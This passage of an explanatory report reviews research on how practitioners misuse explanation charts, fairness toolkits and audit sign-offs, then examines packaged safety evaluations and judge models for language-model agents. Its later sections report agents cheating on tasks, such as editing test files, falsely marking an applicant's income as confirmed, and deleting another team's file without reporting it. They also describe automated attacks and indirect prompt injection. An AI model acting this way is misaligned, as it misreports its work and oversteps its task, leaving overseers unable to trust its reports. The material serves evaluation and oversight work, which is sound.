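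A minority of the survey respondents treated a strange chart as a reason to investigate. One, who had been given rearranged labels, still spotted the false ages and asked, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another refused to consider deployment without a confidence interval and an overall test score. A third wondered whether relying so heavily on marital status would mean approving loans for married people but not single ones. When asked how they would persuade a customer to accept the model, respondents in this minority tended to argue against deploying it.

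On average, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave the model lower readiness ratings, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. But a respondent with only two months' experience worried that the spike in the late thirties reflected one particular group of people, who would get older. Another, with four years' experience, looked at rearranged charts and saw no "red flags".

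### Later experiments

Kaur and colleagues (2020) compared one chart with another, so they could not tell whether people would have done better without a chart. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, a preregistered controlled experiment with 119 practitioners. Some used only ordinary data science code, some also had static charts from SHAP or a GAM, and some had an interactive tool, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool.

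The people with static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as those with none, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Users of interactive tools also settled for wrong answers, and they reported more effort and lower usability. These findings are worse for vendors than those of the 2020 study, because they suggest that adding an explanation tool can leave a data scientist knowing less about the model.

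The researchers think people stop at the first plausible answer. They give the example of a 37-year-old first-class passenger on the Titanic whom a model correctly predicts to have survived. Someone asked what change would reverse the prediction might say an age of 70, since older passengers were less likely to survive. But the model would still predict survival because of the first-class ticket. In an unplanned analysis, experience with machine learning did not prevent such mistakes, while low confidence and scepticism tended to go with accurate answers.

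A smaller study from June 2026 had a more encouraging result. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore the Titanic data with SHAP and then answer ten questions. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. The difference is less than one question, and with so few people and such varied scores it could easily be chance. Still, both groups could evidently answer most questions about the model with the charts at hand.

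The 2026 study doesn't overturn the earlier ones, because it had no group without SHAP and because answering a question about a chart is easier than noticing an error that nobody has mentioned. Its most useful finding is that novices and experts used the tool differently. Novices went through every chart and let the charts guide them, which helped them remember the contents but put them at risk of relying on the tool too much. Experts began with their own hypotheses, skimmed, and used SHAP when it was relevant to a question they already had. A platform's self-service customers are more likely to resemble the novices.

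### When methods disagree

An analyst who doubts a chart might try a second explanation method, which often produces a different chart. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where the first method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and the second showed it favouring approval.

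The researchers based their measures of disagreement on these complaints. If two methods each list five top inputs for an applicant and three appear on both lists, the feature agreement is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. If only one of those three is in the same position on both lists, the rank agreement is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The researchers compared six methods on several kinds of data, and the amount of disagreement varied widely. KernelSHAP and LIME ranked the regions of photographs almost identically, but most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on news articles.

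The methods also disagreed about a neural network trained on COMPAS, a criminal defendant dataset with seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants. Sampling error in KernelSHAP cannot explain this, because seven inputs have only 128 combinations and the researchers used them all. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of German credit applications with 20 inputs, which is closer to the bank's situation.

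Two methods can give different results without either being wrong. In the small lending model, the score rises by 2 for every extra thousand dollars of income. A gradient method, which measures the effect of a tiny change, gives income a value of +2. KernelSHAP gives it −20 when the baseline is the average applicant. An analyst who wants to advise the applicant needs the gradient value, because it shows how the score would change if the applicant earned slightly more. To explain why the applicant scored below average, the analyst needs the KernelSHAP value, which compares the applicant with the average applicant, who earns more.

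Practitioners rarely settled disagreements between explanations by working out which question they were asking. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the pair, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. Their reasons often had nothing to do with the case at hand. A third were based on a method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared, and 23% on the belief that SHAP and LIME were better for tabular data.

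Another 32% preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. This is risky for anyone looking for faults, because they would discard the surprising chart. One participant noticed that a method gave weight only to sensitive inputs such as age and race, and suggested that the data might be biased. A colleague who expected prior convictions to matter most could have picked the other chart and never raised the possibility of bias.

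The paper reports that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules for resolving disagreements between explanations or no idea how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 participants, those who had met the problem at work. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. The other two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

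Many platform customers will never choose between explanation methods. Clarify launched with KernelSHAP as its only method, so its users see one chart, with no indication that another method might have reversed some of the bars. They can still check a chart by changing an input and running the model again. If the analyst raises the refused applicant's income from 40 to 45 and reruns the small model, the score rises from 90 to 100 and the bank approves the loan, whichever baseline the chart used.

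## Acting on the result: when a report changes a decision and when it does not

An analyst can set up an audit properly and read the result correctly without changing any decision. If an audit shows that a bank's model approves women too rarely, someone has to decide whether to delay the launch, rebuild the model or carry on. That decision depends on how the analyst interprets the result and who has the power to act on it. Researchers have studied how analysts run and interpret audits much more than how organizations decide what to do with the results.

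### What newcomers did with a toolkit

In the before-and-after study by Balayn and colleagues, the first task was to build a model predicting which hospital patients would return within 30 days. Twenty of the 30 participants already knew Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 and did only this task. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness. After their tutorial, they worked on a second case, predicting for an insurer who would need a lot of medical care.

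The researchers had planted problems in both datasets. In the hospital's records, the patient's region was a proxy for race. In the insurer's records, weight was missing for many people, most of them women, so deleting incomplete rows would have removed mainly women. The tasks themselves also had problems that no fairness metric would have revealed. For example, the hospital had no justification for its 30-day cut-off, and the insurer might use the predictions to charge sick people more.

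Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and considered how to reduce the gaps. One said a quick check could turn up something they hadn't thought of, which they would then need to explore.

The toolkits had no visible effect on how people thought about other concerns about harm, such as whether an insurer should set prices this way at all. The researchers had wondered whether a toolkit might make people forget such concerns, but found no evidence that it did.

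The newcomers' greater attention to fairness may not have come entirely from the software. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and an interviewer asked throughout why they were taking each step. The newcomers themselves said the discussion, which a platform customer would not get, did more than the toolkit to make them aware of possible harms.

### Taking a toolkit at face value

Twelve of the 30 computed every fairness metric the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the case. They declared the model satisfactory once certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. At the bank, an analyst working this way might see an equal opportunity difference of zero and a disparate impact ratio of 0.75, and approve the model because the first looks good.

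| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None before the session | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| Much | 2 of 11 |

"Much" experience here may mean as little as two years. The group sizes match a breakdown in the paper's supplement, where Balayn and colleagues list nine people with a year or less of experience and eleven with two years or more. Seven of those eleven had exactly two years.

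Computing every metric is a sensible start if somebody then decides which ones matter. The supplement lists 11 participants who would use all the metrics, and four of them also gave reasons for favouring particular ones, such as the consequences of each kind of mistake. Another participant relied on intuition, and would have computed statistical parity and then probably gone "down the list".

The fall from 6 in 10 to 2 in 11 comes from very small groups. If experience made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. A larger sample would settle whether the gap is real but not what causes it. Practice may make people more critical, or critical people may be more likely to stay in the field for two years. The newcomers had also first encountered the subject that afternoon, and might have become more careful after a month.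 Balayn and colleagues say a qualitative study like theirs cannot identify causes with certainty, and they call for quantitative work to check their findings.

### What went with careful use

How participants judged fairness metrics varied most clearly with how they had learned about them. Seven participants had dealt extensively with researchers and three with multidisciplinary teams, and all ten judged metrics by whether they suited the case. Of those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code, half looked at every metric without considering what it meant. One participant's company had invited a Fairlearn developer to run workshops, and the developer taught that writing fairness into code achieves nothing if people don't understand what they are doing.

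Courses had mixed results. A participant who had learned through case studies identified several harms, while four who had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits did not reflect on any during the interview. This comparison covers only five people, so it is a hint at most. Some lessons also seem to have narrowed people's thinking. Three participants who had read a well-known paper about the energy use of large language models recognised the problem for those models but not for simpler ones.

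General skill also helped. Three people who had long experience of machine learning but knew nothing about fairness metrics checked the model's performance on subgroups without being told to. This check is part of a bias audit, though they did not know the term.

Employers influenced what participants did with their knowledge. Participants said it mattered whether the company gave them time to investigate harms, and several had done such work as volunteers. They also said their organisations often set no requirements about harm. Even a team that knows how to close a gap may hesitate to do it. For example, one participant worried that if a company changed some of a model's outputs after the model produced them, the public might think it was adding bias on purpose.

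Very few participants could name anyone at their organisation with clear responsibility for harms. They often said that they could point out a harm, but that the people who had requested the model made the final decision on whether to deploy it. Those people could therefore still have ignored the findings of the 18 participants who used the toolkit more thoughtfully. The study could not show how often this happens because no participant had to persuade a manager or stop a launch as part of it.

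### A checklist without pass marks

Madaio and colleagues asked practitioners what would help them get such a finding taken seriously. As in Holstein and colleagues' earlier interviews, most fairness work at these companies depended on a few committed individuals, who suffered for it. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no set point for raising concerns. Another had watched senior staff tell a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing without worrying about their careers, which is hard advice to follow.

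The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners, drafted a checklist, and revised it through workshops with 38 participants. The checklist covers six stages, from first imagining a system to changing it after launch. Its items are prompts for discussion, such as considering who might be harmed and how, and weighing the expected benefits for each group against the harms. Participants wanted the items to come up when they already paused, so that the checklist would fit into their existing work.

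The checklist deliberately has no pass marks. Some participants feared that a fixed number would be "easy to game". The bank's analyst could game such a number by changing the comparison group, which raises a failing 0.75 to 0.86.

Without a criterion, no result can count as a failure. Under the checklist, the team defines its own fairness criteria and later assesses the system against them. The standard is then set by a team that knows the product, which is better than inheriting 0.80 from a toolkit. But this takes more work, and a team in a hurry can set a standard it knows it will meet.

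Madaio and colleagues warn that a fairness checklist will achieve little in a company whose culture works against it. "I get paid to go fast", one participant said, adding that competitors released something every week. Another said that teams short of time drop whatever is not part of an official process, however good their intentions. A third said that product managers have an incentive to look as though they have done the right thing when they may not have. Staff in such a company will probably complete the checklist quickly and superficially, as several participants expected.

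Accessibility, or whether people with disabilities can use a product, is a more hopeful precedent. One participant recalled that teams at first wouldn't hold back a product over accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". The checklist made the requirements clear, so it didn't matter if only one person asked for the review. This is one person's memory of one company, and accessibility is also easier to check than fairness. A tester can establish whether a screen reader can read a button, but reasonable people can disagree about which fairness metric applies to a loan.

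The paper does not test whether the checklist changes any product. Its findings are about what practitioners expected to help, and the researchers planned pilot studies with teams. They cite evidence from surgery that after hospitals introduced checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen. But in other studies they cite, the effect of surgical checklists depended on the hospital's culture and on how staff introduced them.

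### Warnings while people work

Another remedy is to warn data scientists about a problem while they are creating it. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested this. Retrograde is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code in small blocks. Retrograde tracks the data from one block to the next and displays alerts, which the user can open or ignore. Some alerts point out columns such as race, or columns correlated with it. Others show whether one group has more missing data than another, or how the model's errors differ between groups.

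The researchers paid 51 data scientists $80 each to spend about two hours building a model that would approve or refuse loans with no human review. In the artificial loan records they used, the lender had approved 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants, using a rule that never referred directly to race. One group of 17 saw warnings throughout, a second saw them only near the end, and a third saw none.

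| Of the 17 people in each group | No warnings | Warnings at the end | Warnings throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender in the final model | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Used ZIP code, which was correlated with race | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Deleted every row with missing data | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Would be uncomfortable seeing the model deployed | 8 | 13 | 11 |

The people who got warnings at the end could have gone back and changed the model, but most left race or gender in. One explained that the warnings had "only popped up at the end". Another acknowledged that a model using race and sex couldn't be "exactly fair", but submitted it anyway. This group was the most uneasy about its models but did little more to change them than the people who saw no warnings. When a platform audits a finished model, the user also gets the results at this late stage.

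With 17 people in each group, some of these differences could be luck, and Harrison and colleagues caution against generalising from the counts. Chance would produce a difference as large as 5 against 12 about 4% of the time, and one as large as 5 against 11 about 8%. The evidence that continuous warnings work better than none is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they work better than late ones.

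Removing race from a model leaves proxies for race, such as ZIP code, in place. Nearly as many people used ZIP code with continuous warnings as with no warnings.

The researchers also compared the models' errors across racial groups using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's approvals that match approvals in the records with the share of recorded approvals that the model finds. The average F1 gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups was 0.33 without warnings, 0.23 with late warnings and 0.19 with continuous warnings. The gap in false positive rates, the share of recorded refusals that the model would approve, was about 0.16 in all three conditions.

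F1 is calculated using the lender's past decisions as the correct answers, so a smaller F1 gap does not mean that more Black applicants would get loans. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would have no F1 gap, yet it would approve 13% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, a disparate impact ratio of 0.22.

The best argument for the warnings is that people did not find this information on their own. None of the 34 participants in the other two groups calculated the model's errors separately by race or gender, or checked whether missing data followed a demographic pattern. Several knew how to compute the same error measures for the whole dataset, so they probably could have computed them by group but didn't think to.

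Participants who knew about a problem did not necessarily know how to solve it. Fourteen of the 17 people with continuous warnings felt limited or stuck at some point, compared with eight of those without them. An alert can show that ZIP code is correlated with race, but the lender still has to work out why and decide whether it has a good reason to use the column. Participants wanted clearer instructions, but the researchers hesitated to give them because the right response depends on the case. Participants would probably have found a colleague who knew lending law more useful than a longer alert.

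Warnings also work only if people read them. Fairlearn already contains some, but Balayn and colleagues report that practitioners do not always seem to take them into account. Research on changing data scientists' habits continues. For example, *Towards Responsible Data Science with Behavior Change Interventions*, a doctoral dissertation by Dong (2025), starts from the criticism that the field has concentrated on technical solutions and often overlooked people.

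Harrison and colleagues' experiment shows that warnings can change a model. It is weaker evidence that they would change a launch, because participants could say they would be uncomfortable with deployment without consequences, while an employee who says so a week before a deadline may have to defend it to the head of lending.

### Whether anyone measures the effect

Experiments like this were rare when Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed the field in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*. They examined 37 publications about 27 tools, including ten software toolkits as well as workshop guides and documentation templates. Most of the evaluations assessed usability, or how easily people could use the tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, or whether using the tool causes the intended change in a particular setting.

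Those four papers provide little evidence. Two studied "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third asserted that its tool had a societal impact because it was effective at supporting discussion. All three were about workshop guides, not software. The fourth made the general point that measures of user experience capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

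Usability can work against effectiveness. Many of these tools are meant to make developers stop and question how they usually work, but researchers often judged them by how smoothly they fitted into that work. A bias report that was quick to produce and prompted no questions would do well in such a study. Berman and colleagues also note that an easy tool may encourage people to trust it too much, as some data scientists did with the charts from explanation tools.

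In the typical study, one person used a tool alone. Such a study could show whether an analyst can produce a report, but not what happens when the analyst takes it to a manager who wants to launch soon.

The review is probably weak evidence about commercial platforms. The researchers chose the 27 tools for variety from 145 candidates and did not try to make the sample representative. They gathered the candidates in late 2022, so later experiments such as Retrograde's were too recent to be included. They excluded two tools because they were available only under a commercial licence, and vendors may have tested their own products without publishing the results. All three reviewers worked in industry research, and one of them, Madaio, had led the work on the fairness checklist, whose effect was untested when he and his colleagues published it.

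Berman and colleagues recommend writing down every step by which a tool is supposed to produce its benefit, and then testing as many of the steps as possible. For the bank's audit, the steps might be:

1. The analyst runs the audit and notices that the model approves too few women.
2. The analyst reports this to someone who can delay the launch.
3. That person delays it, and the team changes the model.
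4. The bank approves more women who go on to repay their loans.

A usability study covers the first step. To test the others, a large bank could introduce the audit in a randomly chosen half of its lending teams and compare how many models each half changed or withdrew. Researchers in medicine and education already run such trials, and the US Department of Education maintains a clearinghouse that reviews the evidence on teaching methods. Berman and colleagues point out that people working on responsible AI have not agreed on how to measure success or what would make a suitable control group. Teams also share staff and constantly change their methods, which would make the two halves harder to compare.

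### Three questions for a sign-off

Even without such trials, a director, auditor or regulator can examine an individual sign-off. They can ask who set the threshold and whether that person had already seen the result, what a failing result would have stopped, and who could have overruled it. These questions come from the definition of checkbox use and practitioners' accounts of how companies make decisions, not from experiments. They take little effort to ask, and it is hard to give vague answers to them.

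Suppose the bank's risk committee records on March 3 that every group's approval rate must be at least 0.80 times the highest group's rate. The analyst runs the audit on March 10 and gets 0.75, so the model fails. If the committee had instead set the threshold at 0.70 on March 11, the model would have passed, but the audit would not have influenced the outcome. Readers can distinguish these cases by the dates of the two documents, but not by targets alone, as in Microsoft's PDF scorecard.

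The committee should also record the favourable outcome, the groups, the comparison group, the metric and the minimum number of applicants. Otherwise the analyst can change these choices until the model passes, without changing the threshold. Sometimes the vendor set the threshold, or a colleague copied it from a tutorial along with the example code, so nobody at the bank has decided what counts as unfair.

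A bank auditing its first model may not know what threshold is reasonable. It can run the audit to find out, as long as it does not then present that run as a test the model passed. It may also have good reason to revise a threshold, for instance if it discovers that a group contained only six people. If it keeps the old threshold and the reason for the change on file, an outsider can judge whether the revision was honest.

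The answer to the second question should be specific. A failing result might stop the launch, keep the model out of new branches, or send all borderline applications to an underwriter until the team has found the cause. In the earlier case where the bank had already announced a Monday launch, a ratio of 0.45 would not have stopped it. A bank that monitors a live model should know who gets the alert and whether that person can switch the model off.

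It also helps to ask when a failing audit last delayed or changed a model. If a bank has run 40 audits and none has done so, the audits may be a formality, or they may work so well that teams fix their models before the formal check. Earlier drafts of the reports would show which, because if teams were fixing their models early, the ratios would improve from draft to draft.

Somebody must be able to overrule a failing result, because audits produce false alarms. But if the head of lending has promised the board a launch date and can dismiss the result without giving a reason, the threshold is only advisory. A stronger arrangement is to give the decision to someone whose targets don't depend on the launch, and require them to write down why they are going ahead and when the bank will check again.

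The bank also has to decide whether a launch goes ahead by default when a model fails its audit. At many companies it does, unless the analyst persuades a manager to stop it, which makes the analyst the "stop-ship person" that one of Madaio and colleagues' participants did not want to be. If a failed audit instead blocks the launch until a manager signs an exception, the analyst only has to report the number, and the decision to ignore it is recorded under the manager's name.

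Good answers to all three questions rule out checkbox use, but they don't make the audit correct. A bank could set its threshold in advance, allow a failed audit to stop a launch, require a signature for every exception, and still mistakenly compare refusal rates.

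## Running a packaged safety evaluation on a language model or agent

Packaged tools have a judge model grade most of what the bank's chat assistant writes and does, because the assistant does not approve or refuse anyone and so has no approval rates to compare. The judge model is a new source of error because it can misgrade an answer even when the analyst has set everything up well. A disparate impact ratio, by contrast, is simple arithmetic once the analyst has chosen the outcome and the groups.

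### What customers can run in late 2026

Amazon's product is Bedrock Evaluations, which AWS recommends as a replacement for the language-model part of Clarify. It offers grading by a judge model, older text-matching algorithms or people. For judge models, AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* lists 11 built-in metrics. Eight concern quality, such as whether an answer is correct, complete or professional in tone, and three concern safety, detecting harmful content, stereotypes and refusals. A model should refuse to help a user invent an employer but not to give the bank's opening hours, so somebody has to read the refusal score alongside the prompts.

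Microsoft offers ten risk and safety evaluators on its Foundry platform. Most grade text for content such as hate, violence, self-harm or copyrighted material. The two agent-only evaluators, which cover prohibited actions and leaks of sensitive data, are still in preview.

Foundry also includes an AI Red Teaming Agent, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses. It automates this work with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source attack software. The agent sends attacks, grades each reply with Foundry's evaluators and reports the share of attacks that succeeded. At the launch in April 2025, Microsoft (2025) described trustworthy AI as a continuous practice, "not a one-time checkbox". Microsoft charges customers by the amount of evaluation they use, so repeated scans cost more than a single scan.

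Google's evaluation service has a safety metric that covers violations of safety policies, "such as hate speech or dangerous content", according to Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics*. Agentpedia, a third-party guide, reports that the service is now generally available and includes simulated users, monitors for live traffic and more than 20 ready-made metrics.

In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a company whose software tests AI applications. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, after the purchase closed. In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down Evals, its own evaluation product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI has since made Evals read-only, and *Evaluate external models* gives November 30, 2026 as the planned shutdown date. OpenAI does not say in the March announcement or the June guide whether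 the purchase has closed.

In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep Promptfoo open source and reported more than 350,000 developers as users, 130,000 of them active each month. Customers who move from Evals to Promptfoo use a configuration file instead of a dashboard and have to recreate their tests. OpenAI advises them to validate any rebuilt judge before relying on it.

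Anthropic has released its main evaluation tools as open-source research software. In Petri (October 2025), one model simulates the users and tools that the tested model interacts with, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Bloom (December 2025) generates test scenarios for a behaviour the researcher describes.

| Product | Terms | Ready-made safety tests |
|---|---|---|
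| Bedrock Evaluations | Paid cloud feature | Harmful content, stereotypes, refusals |
| Microsoft Foundry | Paid cloud feature, partly in preview | Ten evaluators and automated attacks |
| Google's evaluation service | Paid cloud feature | Violations of safety policies |
| Promptfoo | Open source | Attacks on an application's security and safety |
| Petri and Bloom | Open-source research releases | Deception and other misaligned behaviour |

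### Harmful text and forbidden actions

Most of the paid tests check whether the text itself is harmful. The bank's agent that marked an applicant's income as confirmed, although the employer had never replied, would pass all of these tests because "Income confirmed" is a harmless sentence. Bedrock's metric for following instructions seems more relevant, but its judge scores the response against the prompt, and neither would show whether the employer had replied.

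Microsoft's check for prohibited actions is the closest of the cloud platforms' ready-made safety tests to an alignment evaluation. It gives a judge the user's request, the agent's reply and the agent's tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a bank's records system. The judge looks for actions that break the customer's policy.

According to Microsoft, the red-teaming software drafts the list of prohibited actions and the customer confirms or edits it. An analyst in a hurry can confirm the draft without reading it. The false income entry would count as a violation only if the list prohibited it, and agents can cheat in ways that nobody thought to prohibit. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) also announced red-team tests of whether an agent keeps to its task, which could catch some of these cases.

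A customer can also write a custom metric. In Bedrock, the bank could instruct the judge to look for claims that the agent's records do not support. But the analyst would then have to define cheating, supply the records and check the judge's work, and the package was supposed to make that kind of specialist work unnecessary. Using Petri also takes programming and similar judgement. A lender without such staff can buy only a preliminary test of its agent's actions, though it can buy a test of what the agent says.

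### One run, from prompts to dashboard

Suppose the analyst tests the assistant in Bedrock with a judge model. Bedrock has no default set of test prompts for this, and AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* tells customers to supply their own. An analyst who writes 200 polite questions about mortgages will probably get a report that shows no problems. Microsoft's red-teaming agent generates the attacks itself, which gives a novice a much harder test, though Microsoft didn't design the attack methods specifically for this bank.

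Next, the system collects the assistant's answers. Bedrock can send the prompts to a model directly, or the bank can upload answers it has already collected. The difference matters because customers use a whole application, often with a filter around the model. In an example on Microsoft's community site, a developer attacked the same application running on three small, older models. The attacks succeeded 0% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 2% with Llama 3.1 and 12.5% with Hermes 3. But GPT-4o mini ran on Azure, whose content filter blocked many of the attacks. The 0% is a fair result for that application, but the bank can't use it to predict how the model would do with another host.

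The judge then grades the answers. Bedrock customers choose the judge from about 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Foundry, Microsoft chooses and hosts the judges for its safety tests. Google also chooses the judge, which for its latest safety metric is Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*. Google Cloud's console supports testing only Gemini models, so a customer who uses it has one Gemini model grading another. If both models fail to recognize the same kind of unsafe answer, the judge will miss those failures.

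Google also updates the metrics by default, and customers who want to keep an old version have to ask for it. These updates can create a false trend. If last month's version caught 60% of harmful answers and this month's catches 90%, the reported failure rate rises by half although the assistant hasn't changed. A bank that compares one month with another should keep using the same version, and test the new version on some old answers before switching.

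A threshold determines whether a score counts as a pass or a fail. Microsoft scores hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm from 0 to 7, and an answer passes at 3 or below unless the customer changes the threshold. On the hate scale, scores of 2 and 3 cover negative remarks about an individual that don't refer to a social group, so a bank's assistant could pass after telling an applicant "You are too irresponsible to have a bank account". The bank could lower the threshold to 1, but scores of 2 and 3 also cover positive statements about a social group and well-founded historical facts, so the stricter setting would also fail an accurate answer about how lenders once treated married women.

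Finally, the dashboard summarizes the run. In Foundry, the summary includes a defect rate, the percentage of answers with undesired content. Bedrock's console displays a histogram of scores and the judge's explanations for the first five prompts in the dataset. The rest of the explanations are in a full report in the customer's storage. If the judge flags 2.8% of answers and the prompts are in random order, there is an 87% chance that all five explanations in the console are for answers it did not flag.

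### What 200 clean runs can establish

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and finds no failures in 200 runs. If the assistant fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance of 200 clean runs is (1 − p)^200. An assistant that fails once in 100 uses would still pass all 200 runs about 13% of the time.

By the usual convention, the bank can rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out is therefore:

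(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The clean report is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, or about 1,500 failures in 100,000 uses. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot distinguish between these cases.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 clean runs, and for 1 in 10,000 it needs about 30,000. Whether this is worth the expense depends on the harm. A rate of 1.5% may be tolerable for clumsy sentences but not for giving one customer's account details to another.

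The calculation treats the 200 runs as a random sample of how people will use the assistant, but an analyst's list of prompts is never a random sample. If half of the prompts are deliberate attacks, the test may be harder than ordinary use, and the true rate could be lower. It could also be much higher if customers often do something the analyst didn't think of, such as pasting in a payslip in another language. Repeating 20 prompts ten times each also produces 200 runs, but covers only 20 situations.

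### When the judge is wrong

Judges do make mistakes, and even a fairly good one can distort the result when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of its answers. The judge catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the good answers. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
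| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The dashboard shows a failure rate of 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 80 of the 278 flagged answers (29%) are real failures. The judge correctly passes 98% of good answers, but there are 99 times as many good answers as bad ones, so it wrongly flags more good answers than it catches bad ones.

The false alarms also hide progress. If the bank's engineers halve the true failure rate to 0.5%, the judge correctly flags 0.4% of all answers and wrongly flags 1.99%. The reported rate falls only from 2.8% to 2.4%, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the work achieved little.

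If the bank knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.0278 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01

But it has to find out the two error rates first. When Amazon previewed its judge feature, AWS promised "humanlike quality" at a fraction of the cost of human graders, which doesn't specify an error rate. Even a judge that does well on correctness could do badly on harmfulness.

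False alarms are easier to measure than missed failures, since someone at the bank can read all 278 flagged answers. The 20 missed failures are among the 9,722 answers that passed, and an analyst who checks a random 300 of these has a better than even chance of finding none. It is more efficient to collect known failures, by writing some or saving them from earlier incidents, and count how many the judge catches.

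The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating by agents in its own evaluations. The monitor read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. UK AISI still treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds. A customer who switches on a packaged judge has not done any of this testing and may not know it is needed.

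In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a judge model was highly effective at detecting when agents cheated on programming problems, as long as the cases were unambiguous. They chose problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by writing in the expected answers or editing the test files, and checked the judge against human reviewers. Running hidden extra tests on the agents' programs added very little. Many of the bank's cases would be more ambiguous. For example, whether the assistant discouraged an applicant from applying is a matter of tone, and two human reviewers could disagree about it.

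Flags are also more often correct when failures are common. If an agent cheats in 20% of runs, the same judge flags 17.6% of all runs, and 91% of those flags are correct. Judge errors are therefore less of a problem for showing that a model is bad than for showing that it is good.

### One test on twenty models

Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes results for 20 models on reward hacking, defined here as cheating to complete an ordinary task, and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by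 several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
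| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The bank cannot judge a model by its maker. The rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell by ten points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If the bank changes the model behind its agent, even to another version from the same company, the old evaluation no longer applies.

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true average could be close to that of Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

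An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. If the bank's work resembles the one bad scenario, the first agent would be a much worse choice. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes the figures for each environment, which a buyer should look at before the average.

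The bank could use the tracker to choose a model, but it could not run the same test on its own agent, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so the companies it ranks can be its customers.

A low rate of cheating doesn't mean a model is safe in other respects. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The bank's agent reads documents from strangers all day, so it needs that protection too.

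### Different scenarios, different rates

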